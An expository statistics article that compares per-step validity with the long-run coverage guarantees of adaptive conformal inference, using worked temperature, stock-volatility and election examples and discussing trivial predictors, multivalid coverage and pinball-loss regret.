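# What Long-Run Coverage Guarantees Give Up Compared with Per-Step Validity

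## Two kinds of coverage guarantee: at each step and over the long run

A prediction set is a set of possible outcomes that a forecaster issues before anyone knows the true one. It is usually an interval for numerical outcomes, such as 12.7 to 17.3 degrees for tomorrow's maximum temperature, and a list for categories, such as the two or three diagnoses that fit a scan. The set covers if it contains the true outcome; otherwise the step counts as a miss. The user chooses a target miss rate α, and α = 0.1 corresponds to 90% coverage.

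A set containing every possible outcome always covers the true one, so the difficulty is covering it often enough with sets small enough to be useful. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attempt this for any predictive model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the mathematical framework to a 2005 book by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues. The classical guarantee is that, at a single step, the set covers the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the new case resembles the old ones in a precise sense.

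Data that arrive over time often violate that condition. Markets, for example, behave differently after new legislation or a major world event. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed a method, ACI, that does not need the condition. ACI guarantees instead that the fraction of misses approaches α over a long enough run. Both guarantees are called "90% coverage", so readers can easily confuse them.

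### Split conformal prediction

The simplest conformal method needs a fitted model, a score and a held-out sample. The score measures how badly a candidate outcome fits the model's prediction. For numerical forecasts, the usual score is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the forecast and y is the candidate. The prediction set contains every candidate whose score is at most a cutoff computed from the held-out sample.

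Suppose a model forecasts daily maximum temperatures, and on nine days held out of training it was off by 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.3 and 3.7 degrees. The user accepts misses on 20% of days, so α = 0.2. With n held-out scores, which here are the errors, the cutoff is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives ⌈0.8 × 10⌉ = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 2.3 degrees. If the model forecasts 15 degrees for the next day, the prediction set runs from 12.7 to 17.3 degrees.

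For 90% coverage, the cutoff is the ninth smallest error, 3.7, which gives an interval from 11.3 to 18.7. For 95% coverage, the cutoff would be the tenth smallest error, but there are only nine. The cutoff is therefore infinite by convention, and the method returns the full set, since nine days are too few to support a 95% claim with anything narrower.

To see why the rule works, suppose the nine old days and the next day are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution is the same in whatever order one lists them. Then, if there are no ties, the next day's error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors. It exceeds the cutoff only if it is one of the two largest, so the probability of a miss is 2/10, as the user asked. In general, the coverage is ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1), which is never below 1 − α, and ties can only raise it.

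The argument depends on exchangeability, not on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model. A model that forecasts 40 degrees every day will have large held-out errors, so its intervals will be very wide, but they will still cover at the stated rate. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are dependent. A run of spring days is not exchangeable if the model's errors grow as the weather becomes less settled. The latest day's error is then more likely to rank high than low, so the 2/10 probability is wrong.

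### What "valid at step t" can mean

The probability in this guarantee is an average, so its meaning depends on what is averaged over. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) distinguishes eight notions of validity by what they hold fixed. Three of them are relevant to the comparison with ACI.

The rank argument establishes marginal coverage, which is averaged over both the held-out days and the day to be forecast. If a large number of forecasters each had nine held-out days and a tenth day to predict, eighty per cent of their forecasts would cover the tenth day's outcome. But any one forecaster may have drawn nine unusually easy days and so have a cutoff that is much too small.

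That forecaster would rather have coverage given the past, where the prediction set has at least a 1 − α probability of containing the next outcome once the earlier data are fixed. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) treats this as the desirable property for online methods. Split conformal prediction achieves it only approximately. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that its coverage given a held-out sample of size n follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1), if the draws are independent, the scores have no ties, and (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number. This distribution has mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2).

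For the nine temperature errors, true coverage follows a Beta(8, 2) distribution, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. About 7% of such samples give true coverage below 60%, and the forecaster cannot tell from the nine errors whether theirs is one of them. With 999 held-out scores, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points. If the n held-out scores are independent draws, the chance that true coverage falls short of the target by Δ or more is at most e^(−2nΔ²), so a large sample makes a sizeable shortfall unlikely. Exchangeability alone does not guarantee this bound.

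Vovk had already proved a bound of this kind for split conformal prediction, and *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference (2022)* reports that nobody had found a comparable finite-sample result for other distribution-free methods. No such result is possible for full conformal prediction without further assumptions. This method refits the model for every candidate outcome instead of holding data out, and it has the same marginal guarantee. But Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, with probability close to α over the training data, its coverage is zero. With α = 0.1, marginal coverage is still 90%, because about one training set in ten gives prediction sets that miss every future outcome, while the others give prediction sets that hardly ever miss.

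Coverage can also be required given the present input. Suppose half the days to be forecast are in summer and half in winter, and the intervals cover on 95% of summer days and 65% of winter days. Marginal coverage is the promised 80%, but coverage in winter is well below that. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) write in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that users want predictions that are valid for a given individual, while a marginal guarantee applies only to the population.

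With two seasons, the remedy is to compute one cutoff from the summer errors and another from the winter errors, since the rank argument applies within each season. When inputs vary continuously, no remedy works without assumptions. Suppose a tiny fraction ε of all cases have input exactly x and outcome y, where x and y are arbitrary. A method with valid coverage given the input must then include y in its set at x with probability at least 1 − α. But if ε is small enough, a sample of n cases will almost certainly contain none of these special cases and will look just like a sample from the distribution without them. So the method must include y under that distribution too, with probability at least 1 − α − nε. As ε goes to zero, this bound approaches 1 − α. Since y was arbitrary, every outcome belongs to the set with probability at least 1 − α, and if outcomes are unbounded numbers, the set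 has infinite length at least that often.

### When the outcome may be anything

All of this assumed that the data are independent or at least exchangeable. Without that assumption, the next outcome could be anything, as if an adversary had chosen it after studying the forecaster's method.

Suppose a forecaster's prediction set depends only on the past data and the present input, with no random element. If the set leaves out even one outcome, that outcome may come next, and on that sequence the set misses with certainty. A 90% guarantee for this step must hold on that sequence too, so only the set of all outcomes can satisfy it. Srinivas (2025) starts from this observation in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* and studies averages over time instead.

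A forecaster can guarantee 90% coverage at each step by randomising, but the resulting sets are useless. It can issue the full set with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise, without using the data. The set then covers whatever outcome the adversary fixed before the draw with probability 0.9. Other ways of randomising can't do much better. Each outcome must belong to the random set with probability at least 0.9, and the expected length of the set is the integral of these probabilities over all outcomes. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the expected length is therefore at least 0.9.

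Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, prove that the data cannot reveal when it is safe to issue a narrower prediction set, even in a setting where the forecaster has more information than usual. The forecaster sees the current outcomes of related series before predicting the target series, much as completed U.S. trading sessions are available when the Tokyo market opens. Without assuming a link between the series or between the rounds, there are two possible worlds that agree on everything observable before the target outcome arrives, but their method misses with probability 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Any reason to favour the first world must therefore come from outside the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that, for arbitrary sequences, long-run coverage is generally the best one can hope for.

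### How ACI reaches its target

ACI keeps the scores and the held-out sample and changes the miss rate it asks of them. At step t it builds the set that split conformal prediction would build for a miss rate of α_t, the working level. Once the outcome is in, let err_t be 1 for a miss and 0 for a success. The next working level is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where the step size γ is a small positive number. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments because it kept the working level fairly steady and still let it follow shifts in the data. With that value and α = 0.1, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which widens the next set. A success raises it by 0.0005 and narrows the next set. Nine successes thus undo one miss, and the working level can stay in the same region only if misses come at about one step in ten.

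The rest of the proof shows that the working level α_t stays bounded. The level can leave the range from 0 to 1, and ACI issues the full set when it is below 0 and the empty set when it is above 1. The full set always contains the outcome, so err_t = 0 and the level rises. The empty set always misses, so err_t = 1 and the level falls. Each update moves the level by less than γ, so if it starts between 0 and 1, it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, whatever the data.

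Now add up the updates from step 1 to step T. All the intermediate levels cancel, as in a telescope folding shut. Writing M_T for the number of misses in the first T steps, what remains is

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − M_T),

and after rearrangement

M_T/T − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT).

On the left stands the gap between the actual miss rate and the target. On the right, α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, so the numerator is at most α_1 + γ and at least −(1 − α_1 + γ). Hence

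|M_T/T − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(γT).

The proof of ACI's long-run coverage guarantee does not use probability. It also does not depend on which sets ACI issues while its working level is between 0 and 1. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024) point out in *Beyond Conformal Predictors* that completely random sets would work there, since the proof uses only the full and empty sets issued at the two ends of that range.

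With α = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and a working level that starts at 0.1, the numerator is 0.905 and the bound is 181/T. The bound therefore guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of 10% only once T reaches 18,100, which takes less than two weeks with a forecast every minute but almost fifty years with daily forecasts. The bound rules out nothing for the first 201 steps, because a miss rate cannot differ from 10% by more than 90 points.

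The figure of 181 is somewhat pessimistic for a user worried about misses, though, because it comes from the case in which the working level ends at its ceiling, which happens when there have been too few misses. Too many misses push the level towards its floor, which is much nearer to the starting point, so the same calculation gives (0.1 + 0.005)/0.005 = 21. With these settings, the number of misses under ACI never exceeds αT by more than 21, and from step 2,100 onwards the overall miss rate cannot exceed 11%. This limit is small because the working level starts low, and starting at 0.5 would raise it to 101.

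A larger step size also tightens the bound. At γ = 0.05 the 181 becomes 19, but each miss then moves the working level by 0.045, so the sets vary more in width. Gibbs and Candès doubt that the bound can be improved without knowing something about the starting point. They consider a simple case in which a single working level α* would give the right coverage at every step, and replace the random errors with their averages. The gap between α_t and α* then shrinks geometrically, and the miss rate differs from its target by an amount that approaches |α_1 − α*|/(γT). Because α* could be anywhere between 0 and 1, a guarantee for all data has to allow for the worst starting point.

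Many later papers describe a slightly different form of ACI that updates the score cutoff directly: q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α), where η is the step size. If all scores lie between 0 and some number B, the same telescoping argument applies. The cutoff again stays bounded because the updates reverse at the extremes. For example, a cutoff above B includes every outcome, so the next update lowers it. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) bounds the difference between M_T and αT by (B + η)/η.

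The proof of long-run coverage has a gap if the method cannot issue the whole real line as a prediction set. Tu and Giesecke consider that set too uninformative to issue, so their method uses a finite set when its working level gets very low. Because a finite set can miss, the level no longer has an automatic lower bound, and they need an extra condition on the data to recover long-run coverage. They also point out that the update assumes the forecaster learns whether each set covered the outcome. When an outcome is never observed, a miss on that round goes unrecorded, and their method leaves the working level unchanged. To extend the guarantee to those rounds, they have to assume that outcomes go missing completely at random.

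### A probability and a count

The per-step guarantee concerns the probability of coverage under an assumption, while the ACI bound concerns the number of misses in the one sequence that actually occurred. Srinivas calls the two types of guarantee incomparable, and examples show that each can hold without the other.

Suppose a daily forecaster misses on seven Mondays in ten and never on any other day. Its miss rate is exactly 10%, so it meets the long-run target. But its chance of covering on a Monday is only 30%, and the weekly average doesn't help someone who has to make a decision that day. Liang and colleagues point out more generally that a correct long-run frequency does not ensure reliable coverage at any individual time. *conformalForecast (2026)*, which describes a software package for such forecasts, notes that neither marginal validity nor long-run calibration implies coverage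 in every local window.

Conversely, valid marginal coverage at every step does not guarantee long-run coverage for each forecaster. The temperature forecasters' method has valid marginal coverage of 80% at every step, yet 7% of them drew nine held-out days that gave them true coverage below 60%. If they keep using the same nine errors, they will miss on more than 40% of days as long as the weather's distribution stays the same. Marginal validity permits this because other forecasters' higher coverage brings the average up to 80%.

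Updating the sample removes this problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues present Vovk's result that if the data are exchangeable, scores never tie and each new case joins the sample, then misses at different steps are independent. By the law of large numbers, the miss rate then converges to α. Exact coverage given the past, at every step, would also ensure this. So the stronger forms of per-step validity do guarantee long-run coverage, but only with probability one and only under the assumptions that made them valid.

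An ordinary sequence can show this. Suppose a model goes slowly out of date and its error grows a little every day, so that each new error is the largest so far. Split conformal prediction at α = 0.1, using all past errors, misses every day from the tenth onwards. ACI would keep its long-run miss rate at 10% on the same sequence, but with the same past errors it could cover the outcome only by issuing the full set, which it would do nine days in ten.

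The two guarantees also require different things of a good forecaster. One version of long-run validity requires only that the miss rate not exceed α in the limit, so a forecaster who always issues the full set satisfies it. ACI's bound is two-sided, so it also limits how few misses there can be. With α = 0.1, even if the model became perfect, ACI would keep narrowing its sets until they missed one time in ten. The bound also keeps the number of misses closer to its target, αT, than chance would. Gui and colleagues consider an ideal forecaster who knows the distribution of independent data and covers with probability exactly 1 − α at each step, given the past. The number of misses still fluctuates around αT, with a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)T), which is 300 misses for α = 0.1 and a million steps. ACI's bound on the distance from αT does not grow with the number of steps and is still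 181 misses, so after a million steps the ideal per-step forecaster would break it more often than not.

The two guarantees also differ in what a user can check. Split conformal prediction loses its guarantee when exchangeability fails, and the user can't tell this from the next interval. The ACI bound holds for any data, so if the log of a system with the settings above shows 22 more misses than αT, the code has a bug. A log that stays within the bound is evidence that the updates ran correctly, but it doesn't show how likely the next set is to cover the outcome.

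## Stock volatility through the 2008 crisis: what the long-run guarantee provides

Stock prices are a familiar case in which exchangeability fails. A share's price may move little for years and then a great deal for months, so errors from the calm years are poor predictors of the errors that follow. In 2021, Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on daily opening stock prices from *The Wall Street Journal*.

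### Forecasting the size of the next move

The return R_t is the relative change in price since the previous day, and the quantity to forecast is its square, V_t = R_t², which measures the day's volatility. The forecasts came from GARCH(1,1), a standard model in economics. It treats each return as a normal variable with mean zero and a variance that changes daily:

σ_t² = ω + τV_{t−1} + βσ_{t−1}².

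A large move yesterday raises today's variance, and the effect fades over the following days. Gibbs and Candès refitted the three coefficients every day using the previous 1,250 trading days, about five years. Their score was the relative error, |V_t − σ_t²|/σ_t², and they took the cutoff from the last 1,250 scores. A comparison method with a fixed level of 0.1 always used the 90th percentile. ACI started at the same percentile and changed it after every outcome, with γ = 0.005. Both methods used the same model and past scores, so only the percentile differed.

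Suppose the model forecasts a standard deviation of 2% and returns follow the model exactly. The 90th percentile of the scores is then 1.71, and the prediction set covers any day on which the price moves by less than 3.3% in either direction. If the true standard deviation doubles to 4% while the forecast stays at 2%, the fixed-level method keeps its 3.3% limit and misses on 41% of days. A limit of 6.6% would restore 90% coverage, but that is the 99.9th percentile of the old scores, which corresponds to a working level of 0.001. ACI moves its working level towards 0.001 as misses accumulate.

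### Coverage in two-year windows

Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over the 500 trading days around each date. For comparison, they simulated sequences in which each day is independently a miss with probability 0.1, as it would be for an ideal per-step forecaster. Coverage over 500 such days has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, so even the ideal forecaster's curve fluctuates slightly.

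The paper displays four stocks. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) identifies them as Nvidia, AMD, BlackBerry and the mortgage company Fannie Mae. On all four, ACI's coverage stayed within the range of the simulated sequences. The fixed-level method's coverage moved far from 90%, and during the 2008 crisis the method failed to cover Fannie Mae's volatility.

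Gibbs and Candès examined twelve stocks and indices and chose these four stocks because the fixed-level method had clearly failed on them. The four therefore overstate how often a fixed level fails and exaggerate the usual gap between the two methods. They overstate ACI's own performance much less, since ACI also did well on the other eight, which are shown in the appendix.

Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, repeated the AMD experiment on 5,283 daily prices from 2000 to 2020 and also found overall coverage close to 90%. They then added noise to each day's return once for every number from 1 to 20 that divides the day's index. Overall coverage remained near its target, but ACI undercovered most of the groups of days that share a divisor, some by 10 to 20 percentage points.

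They also raised the more general objection that ACI might reach 90% by swinging between sets that are too wide and sets that are too narrow. It would then cover too often when its working level is low and too seldom when the level is high. In their 2023 paper, Gibbs and Candès checked this for a successor to ACI that runs eight step sizes in parallel and weights them by recent performance. For the same four stocks, they sorted the days by working level and found coverage close to 90% in most groups. This is good evidence against the objection for the successor, but they did not report the same check for ACI with a single step size.

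### Election counties in time-zone order

The second dataset in the 2021 paper comes from the 2020 US presidential election. On election night, *The Washington Post* used a conformal method to predict vote totals in counties that had not yet reported. Counties would be exchangeable if they reported in random order, but eastern counties tend to report before western ones, and small rural counties before large urban ones.

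Gibbs and Candès reproduced the first of these patterns with 3,111 counties. They ordered the counties by time zone, with the eastern zone first and Hawaii last, and randomly within each zone. They began predicting Joe Biden's vote after the first 500 counties. At each step they used a random three quarters of the earlier counties to fit a model and the rest to compute scores. The model, a linear quantile regression, uses a county's age structure, ethnic make-up, income and education to estimate a lower and an upper limit for the change in its Democratic vote since 2016. The score measures how far the true change falls outside those limits.

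Over windows of 300 counties, the fixed-level method's coverage dropped sharply whenever the time zone changed. ACI's coverage stayed near 90% throughout, and its deviations were again similar to those expected from independent misses.

The paper shows these drops only as a curve, but a related experiment gives an idea of their size. In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) trained on 1,119 counties in the eastern time zone and predicted the other 1,957. With a target of 90%, unadjusted conformal prediction covered 74.3% of them using least squares and 78.2% using quantile regression. ACI could not have helped in that design, because it adjusts only to outcomes that arrive between predictions. Even in the 2021 experiment, ACI's task was easier than it would be on election night, since each county's result came in before the next prediction. Gibbs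 and Candès list delayed and batched outcomes among the open problems.

### When the best working level moves slowly

To study how likely ACI is to miss on a particular day, Gibbs and Candès add assumptions about the data. They assume that the environment has a hidden state, such as a calm or turbulent market, that follows a Markov chain, so tomorrow's state depends only on today's. Given the states, the data on different days are independent. They also assume that the forecasting model and the sample of old scores stay fixed, and that ACI has run long enough that its starting point no longer matters.

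In each state there is a best working level, at which the probability of a miss is exactly α. In the example with the doubled standard deviation, it is 0.1 before the change and 0.001 afterwards. Let M_t be the actual probability of a miss on day t, given the state and ACI's working level, and let Δ be the average distance the best level moves from one day to the next. Suppose also that changing the working level by some amount changes the miss probability by at most L times as much. Then

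E[(M_t − α)²] ≤ L(1 + γ)Δ/γ + Lγ/2.

The proof tracks the squared distance between the working level and the best level. When the working level is too high, the chance of a miss exceeds α, so the update lowers the level on average, and when it is too low the update raises it. These corrections reduce the squared distance by at least (2γ/L)(M_t − α)² on average. The randomness of each update adds at most γ² to the squared distance, and the movement of the best level adds at most 2(1 + γ)Δ on average. Because the process has settled down, the average squared distance stays constant, so the reduction cannot exceed the sum of these two additions. Dividing by 2γ/L gives the bound.

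A larger γ reduces the first term, which measures the effect of lagging behind, but increases the second because a single unlucky miss moves the working level further. With γ = 0.005, it takes 18 misses beyond the target rate to lower the level from 0.1 to 0.01, while with γ = 0.05 it takes only about two. The bound is smallest at γ = √(2Δ), so faster change calls for larger steps. In the experiments, ACI with a very small γ behaved much like the fixed-level method.

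The bound is numerically weak. In the ideal case where the old scores give the right percentiles in every state (L = 1), the step size of 0.005 is optimal if the best level moves by 0.0000125 a day, which is at most about 0.003 over a trading year. Even then the bound is 0.005, which allows a typical deviation (the root mean square) of seven percentage points from the target miss rate. If the best level moves by 0.0001 a day, the bound allows 15 points. Some of the slack comes from the proof, which replaces (α − err_t)² by 1 although its average is only 0.09 when α = 0.1. When there is no shift, using 0.09 would lower the limit from 5 points to 1.5.

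A companion theorem bounds the probability that the miss rate over T days differs from its target by ε or more. The first term of the bound, 2e^(−Tε²/8), has the same form as a bound for independent misses. ACI achieves this because each miss widens the next sets, which makes further misses less likely. The second term allows for environments that stay for long periods in states where ACI's coverage is off. The theorem helps explain why the miss rates in the windows resemble those of independent misses, but it could not have predicted how closely, because for 500 days the first term alone drops below 5% only for deviations of more than 24 percentage points.

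The assumptions also do not fit the experiments, because Gibbs and Candès refitted the model and updated the scores at every step. They did not expect the assumptions to hold exactly anywhere, but considered the results representative of ACI's behaviour. In their 2023 paper, they say nobody can reasonably expect to meet three requirements in practice: a known rate of shift, hidden Markov data and a model that is never refitted. For the successor method, they replace these with milder conditions on how smoothly the miss probability varies, and bound the average error over any interval of a chosen length. Slow movement of the best level still matters for this method.

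The choice of score affects that movement. If GARCH is right, the relative error has the same distribution every day, so the same working level is always best. The plain error, |V_t − σ_t²|, varies with the market's variance, so the best level changes too. When Gibbs and Candès reran the stock experiment with the plain error, ACI's coverage swung much further from 90%, and a larger γ could only partly correct this.

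*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) extends both results to forecasts whose outcomes arrive τ steps later. In the hidden Markov bound, Δ becomes the average movement of the best level over τ steps instead of one. The long-run bound becomes τ times as large, because the method amounts to running τ separate copies of ACI in rotation. With the settings used here, a ten-day delay raises the limit on the difference between the number of misses and αT from 181 to 1,810.

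### What the theorem guaranteed and what the data added

Once the crisis changed the distribution of the scores, the fixed-level method's per-step guarantee no longer held, and nothing limited how many days it could miss. ACI's long-run guarantee held throughout. The AMD series leaves roughly 4,000 days to predict after the first 1,250. Whatever the market did, ACI could exceed the target number of misses by at most 21, so its coverage over the whole period could not have fallen below about 89.5%.

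For a single 500-day window, the same argument rules out only coverage below about 50%. The curves stay much closer to 90% than the assumption-free theorem guarantees, so this closeness is an empirical result for these stocks and this score. The rerun with the plain error confirms this, because the theorem applies equally to both scores but coverage in the windows stayed close to 90% with only one of them.

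Two-year windows can also hide a few weeks of poor coverage. In *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage*, Han and Lin (2026) forecast the gap between each day's highest and lowest price for 11 exchange-traded funds and 50 large US stocks from 2012 to 2025. They used the same α and γ, but drew the cutoff from only the last 250 errors and kept the working level between 0.001 and 0.30. Their intervals are always finite, so the assumption-free guarantee does not cover this variant. Overall coverage was still 90.0% in both groups.

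On the 156 days that followed a close of 30 or more in the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, coverage was only 75.8% for the funds and 77.6% for the stocks. With a fixed level, coverage on those days was lower still, at 69.9% and 72.7%, although overall coverage was also about 90%. Adaptation thus recovered five or six points of a shortfall of 17 to 20. The remaining shortfall barely lowers the overall average, because such days made up less than 5% of the total and coverage on the other days was slightly above target. It would also be hard to detect in a 500-day window. Sixty days at 75% coverage add nine extra misses, which lowers the window's coverage by 1.8 points, not much more than the 1.3-point standard deviation of independent misses.

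## A predictor that ignores the data and still meets the target

ACI's long-run guarantee held through the 2008 crisis because its proof requires no assumptions about the data. A forecaster can get a tighter version of the same guarantee without looking at the data, by issuing the full set for nine days and the empty set on the tenth, then repeating the cycle.

### Nine full sets and one empty set

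The full set cannot miss and the empty set always does, so this alternating predictor misses on days 10, 20, 30 and so on, whatever the outcomes are. After T days it has missed ⌊T/10⌋ times, where the brackets mean rounding down. That number is never above T/10 and never more than 0.9 below it, so

0 ≤ 0.1 − M_T/T ≤ 0.9/T.

The corresponding bound for ACI, with the settings used so far, is 181/T. The alternating predictor's miss rate is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of 10% from day 90, while ACI's is guaranteed to be that close only from day 18,100. For other values of α, the predictor issues the empty set on each day t when ⌊αt⌋ goes up by one, and the number of misses stays within one of αT.

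None of these sets is useful, since a set for tomorrow's temperature would allow either every temperature or none. Srinivas explains that coverage is usually treated as a proxy for small sets because a method that must not cover too often has to exclude some outcomes. The alternating predictor meets that requirement by excluding every outcome one day in ten.

Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) point out in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* that ACI itself turns into this predictor if its step size is large enough. Suppose ACI updates the cutoff directly, with α = 0.1, errors between 0 and 10 degrees, a starting cutoff of zero and a step size of η = 100. Unless the first forecast is exactly right, the first set misses and the cutoff jumps to 90. The cutoff then falls by 10 after each success, so for nine days every set contains all possible outcomes. The next day,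 the cutoff is back at zero and the set misses again. The bound on the distance between M_T and αT is (B + η)/η with B = 10, which is only 1.1 misses at this step size, compared with 101 at η = 0.1. A user who chose the step size by the coverage bound alone would therefore end up with the alternating predictor.

Several papers use this predictor to argue that long-run coverage needs a second requirement. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* calls the predictor "cheating" and asks for correct coverage at each cutoff. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) asks for low regret, a measure of loss explained below. Its version of the predictor issues all the full sets first and the empty ones last, so over 1,000 days it reaches its 90% target only by missing on each of the last 100. The paper notes that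 alternating the two kinds of set makes the bound hold throughout.

Liu and colleagues define a "Trivial Predictor" of this kind as a baseline for their experiments. They leave it out of their results tables, but we can work out from its construction how it would have done. In their experiment with American Express share prices, the target was 95% coverage. The six methods they compared covered between 92.0% and 95.6% of outcomes, and their longest runs of misses lasted from 3 to 15 days. The trivial predictor would have come first on both measures, because its coverage would have been within one miss of 95% and it never misses twice in a row. It would have come last on size, with an infinite average and median, whereas the paper's own method had an average width of 14.8 and covered 93.2%. Liu and colleagues call coverage alone "a meaningless metric" and compare methods by plotting average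 size against coverage.

### Letting a coin decide

Per-step guarantees also allow useless sets. A forecaster has per-step validity if they privately toss a biased coin and issue the full set with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise. Srinivas makes the same point in a footnote about a predictor that outputs a random subset.

The coin-flipping predictor even satisfies the stronger forms of per-step validity. The coin is independent of the past data and the present input, so the chance of covering is 90% given either of them. For unbounded outcomes, its sets are infinite with probability exactly 0.9, and no method with assumption-free 90% coverage given the input can produce infinite sets less often.

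Its misses are also independent of each other, each with probability 0.1. A log of only its hits and misses would look just like that of an ideal forecaster who knew the distribution of the data. The predictor's number of misses therefore fluctuates as much as the ideal forecaster's, and far more than the alternating predictor's.

The 90% coverage is an average over a coin flip, and the user can tell the result from the set. A full set is certain to contain the outcome and an empty set is certain to miss it, so the predictor never issues a set with a 90% chance of containing the outcome. The 90% coverage therefore fails to hold conditional on the set issued.

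Split conformal prediction allows the same thing if the forecaster chooses a bad enough score. Suppose the score on each day is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, the same for every candidate outcome. The prediction set then contains every candidate if that day's number is at most the cutoff, and is empty otherwise. The rank argument applies to these scores as to any others, so marginal coverage holds. In practice people use sensible scores, such as the absolute error, but the guarantee doesn't require them to.

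### Correct coverage for each cutoff

One remedy is to check coverage separately for each cutoff the forecaster uses. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* rescales the cutoffs to between 0 and 1 and divides that range into equal bands. Coverage must be close to the target among the rounds whose cutoff falls in each band, with a tolerance that shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

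If the scores are absolute errors, both predictors fail this test because coverage is 100% in the top band and 0% in the bottom one. The test also detects milder mixtures, such as a method that averages 90% coverage by alternating between cutoffs with 99% and 81% coverage. Gibbs and Candès applied a test of this kind to their successor to ACI when they sorted days by working level.

The paper's algorithm, MVP, passes the test on arbitrary data. In a band with n rounds, its coverage differs from the target by order 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Chance would produce about the same difference if every set had exactly the right probability of covering. An earlier method guaranteed only √T/n, where T is the total number of rounds. For a band with 400 of 10,000 rounds, the two rates are 5 and 25 percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even MVP's guarantee is weak for a cutoff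 that it has used only a few times.

A user who receives a set from MVP knows that sets with about this cutoff have covered at about the right rate. This is more than the alternating predictor offers, but it is still an average over many rounds. The forecaster whose misses all fall on Mondays passes the test if its intervals all have the same width, because they then fall in a single band with 90% coverage. MVP can also meet the target on Mondays, but only if the user specifies Mondays as a group in advance.

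The test result also depends on the score. With the random-number score, the coin-flipping predictor uses a cutoff of 0.9 every day. Coverage at that cutoff is 90%, so the predictor passes, even though it produces the same full and empty sets as before. Using the absolute error as the score prevents this, because the cutoff then determines the width of the interval.

### Low regret in pinball loss

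A second remedy charges the forecaster for cutoffs that are too high or too low. Let q be the cutoff and s the score of the true outcome. The pinball loss is

- α(q − s) if the set covers,
- (1 − α)(s − q) if it misses.

With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 for each degree of unnecessary width and 0.9 for each degree by which the set falls short. Raising a fixed cutoff slightly increases the loss on days when the set covers the outcome and reduces it nine times as fast on days when the set misses. The total loss is therefore lowest at the 90th percentile of the scores, where the set covers the outcome on nine days for every miss. The forecaster's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed cutoff, chosen in hindsight.

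Bhatnagar and colleagues apply this to a case in which scores can range from 0 to D but always equal D/2. In place of the empty set they use a cutoff of zero, which misses here as well. Suppose D is 10 degrees, so the forecast is off by 5 degrees every day. A fixed cutoff of 5 has no loss. The alternating predictor loses 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on each of nine days and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on the tenth, which makes 9 per cycle. In general its regret is

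(1 − α)T × αD/2 + αT × (1 − α)D/2 = α(1 − α)DT,

or 9,000 after 10,000 days.

ACI does much better because its update is gradient descent on this loss. The slope of the loss at q is α after a success and −(1 − α) after a miss, and ACI moves the cutoff in the opposite direction by η times the slope. If the cutoff starts at zero, the standard bound on ACI's regret, which Liu and colleagues restate, is D²/(2η) plus η/2 times the sum of the squared slopes. For D = 10 and η = 0.1, the regret is at most 905 over 10,000 days, on any data with scores in that range. At η = 100 the bound is over 400,000, which gives the user a reason to avoid the very large step sizes that tighten the coverage bound.

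Low regret does not ensure coverage. In the example with constant errors, the fixed cutoff of 5 has no loss and covers every day, ten points above the target. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, give an example that is worse for the user. The target is 50% coverage, the scores alternate between 0.5 and 1, and the forecaster alternates between cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.9. Each cutoff is 0.1 below the score, for a loss of 0.05 per round. The best fixed cutoffs, which are all those from 0.5 to 1, average a loss of 0.125 per round. (The paper prints both losses at twice these values, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The forecaster therefore has negative regret and zero coverage.

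The same thing can happen with a 90% target if the misses are narrower. With cutoffs of 0.49 and 0.99, the forecaster loses 0.009 per round and the best fixed cutoff loses 0.025. The forecaster loses less, despite missing every time, because its cutoffs follow the scores closely and a fixed cutoff can't.

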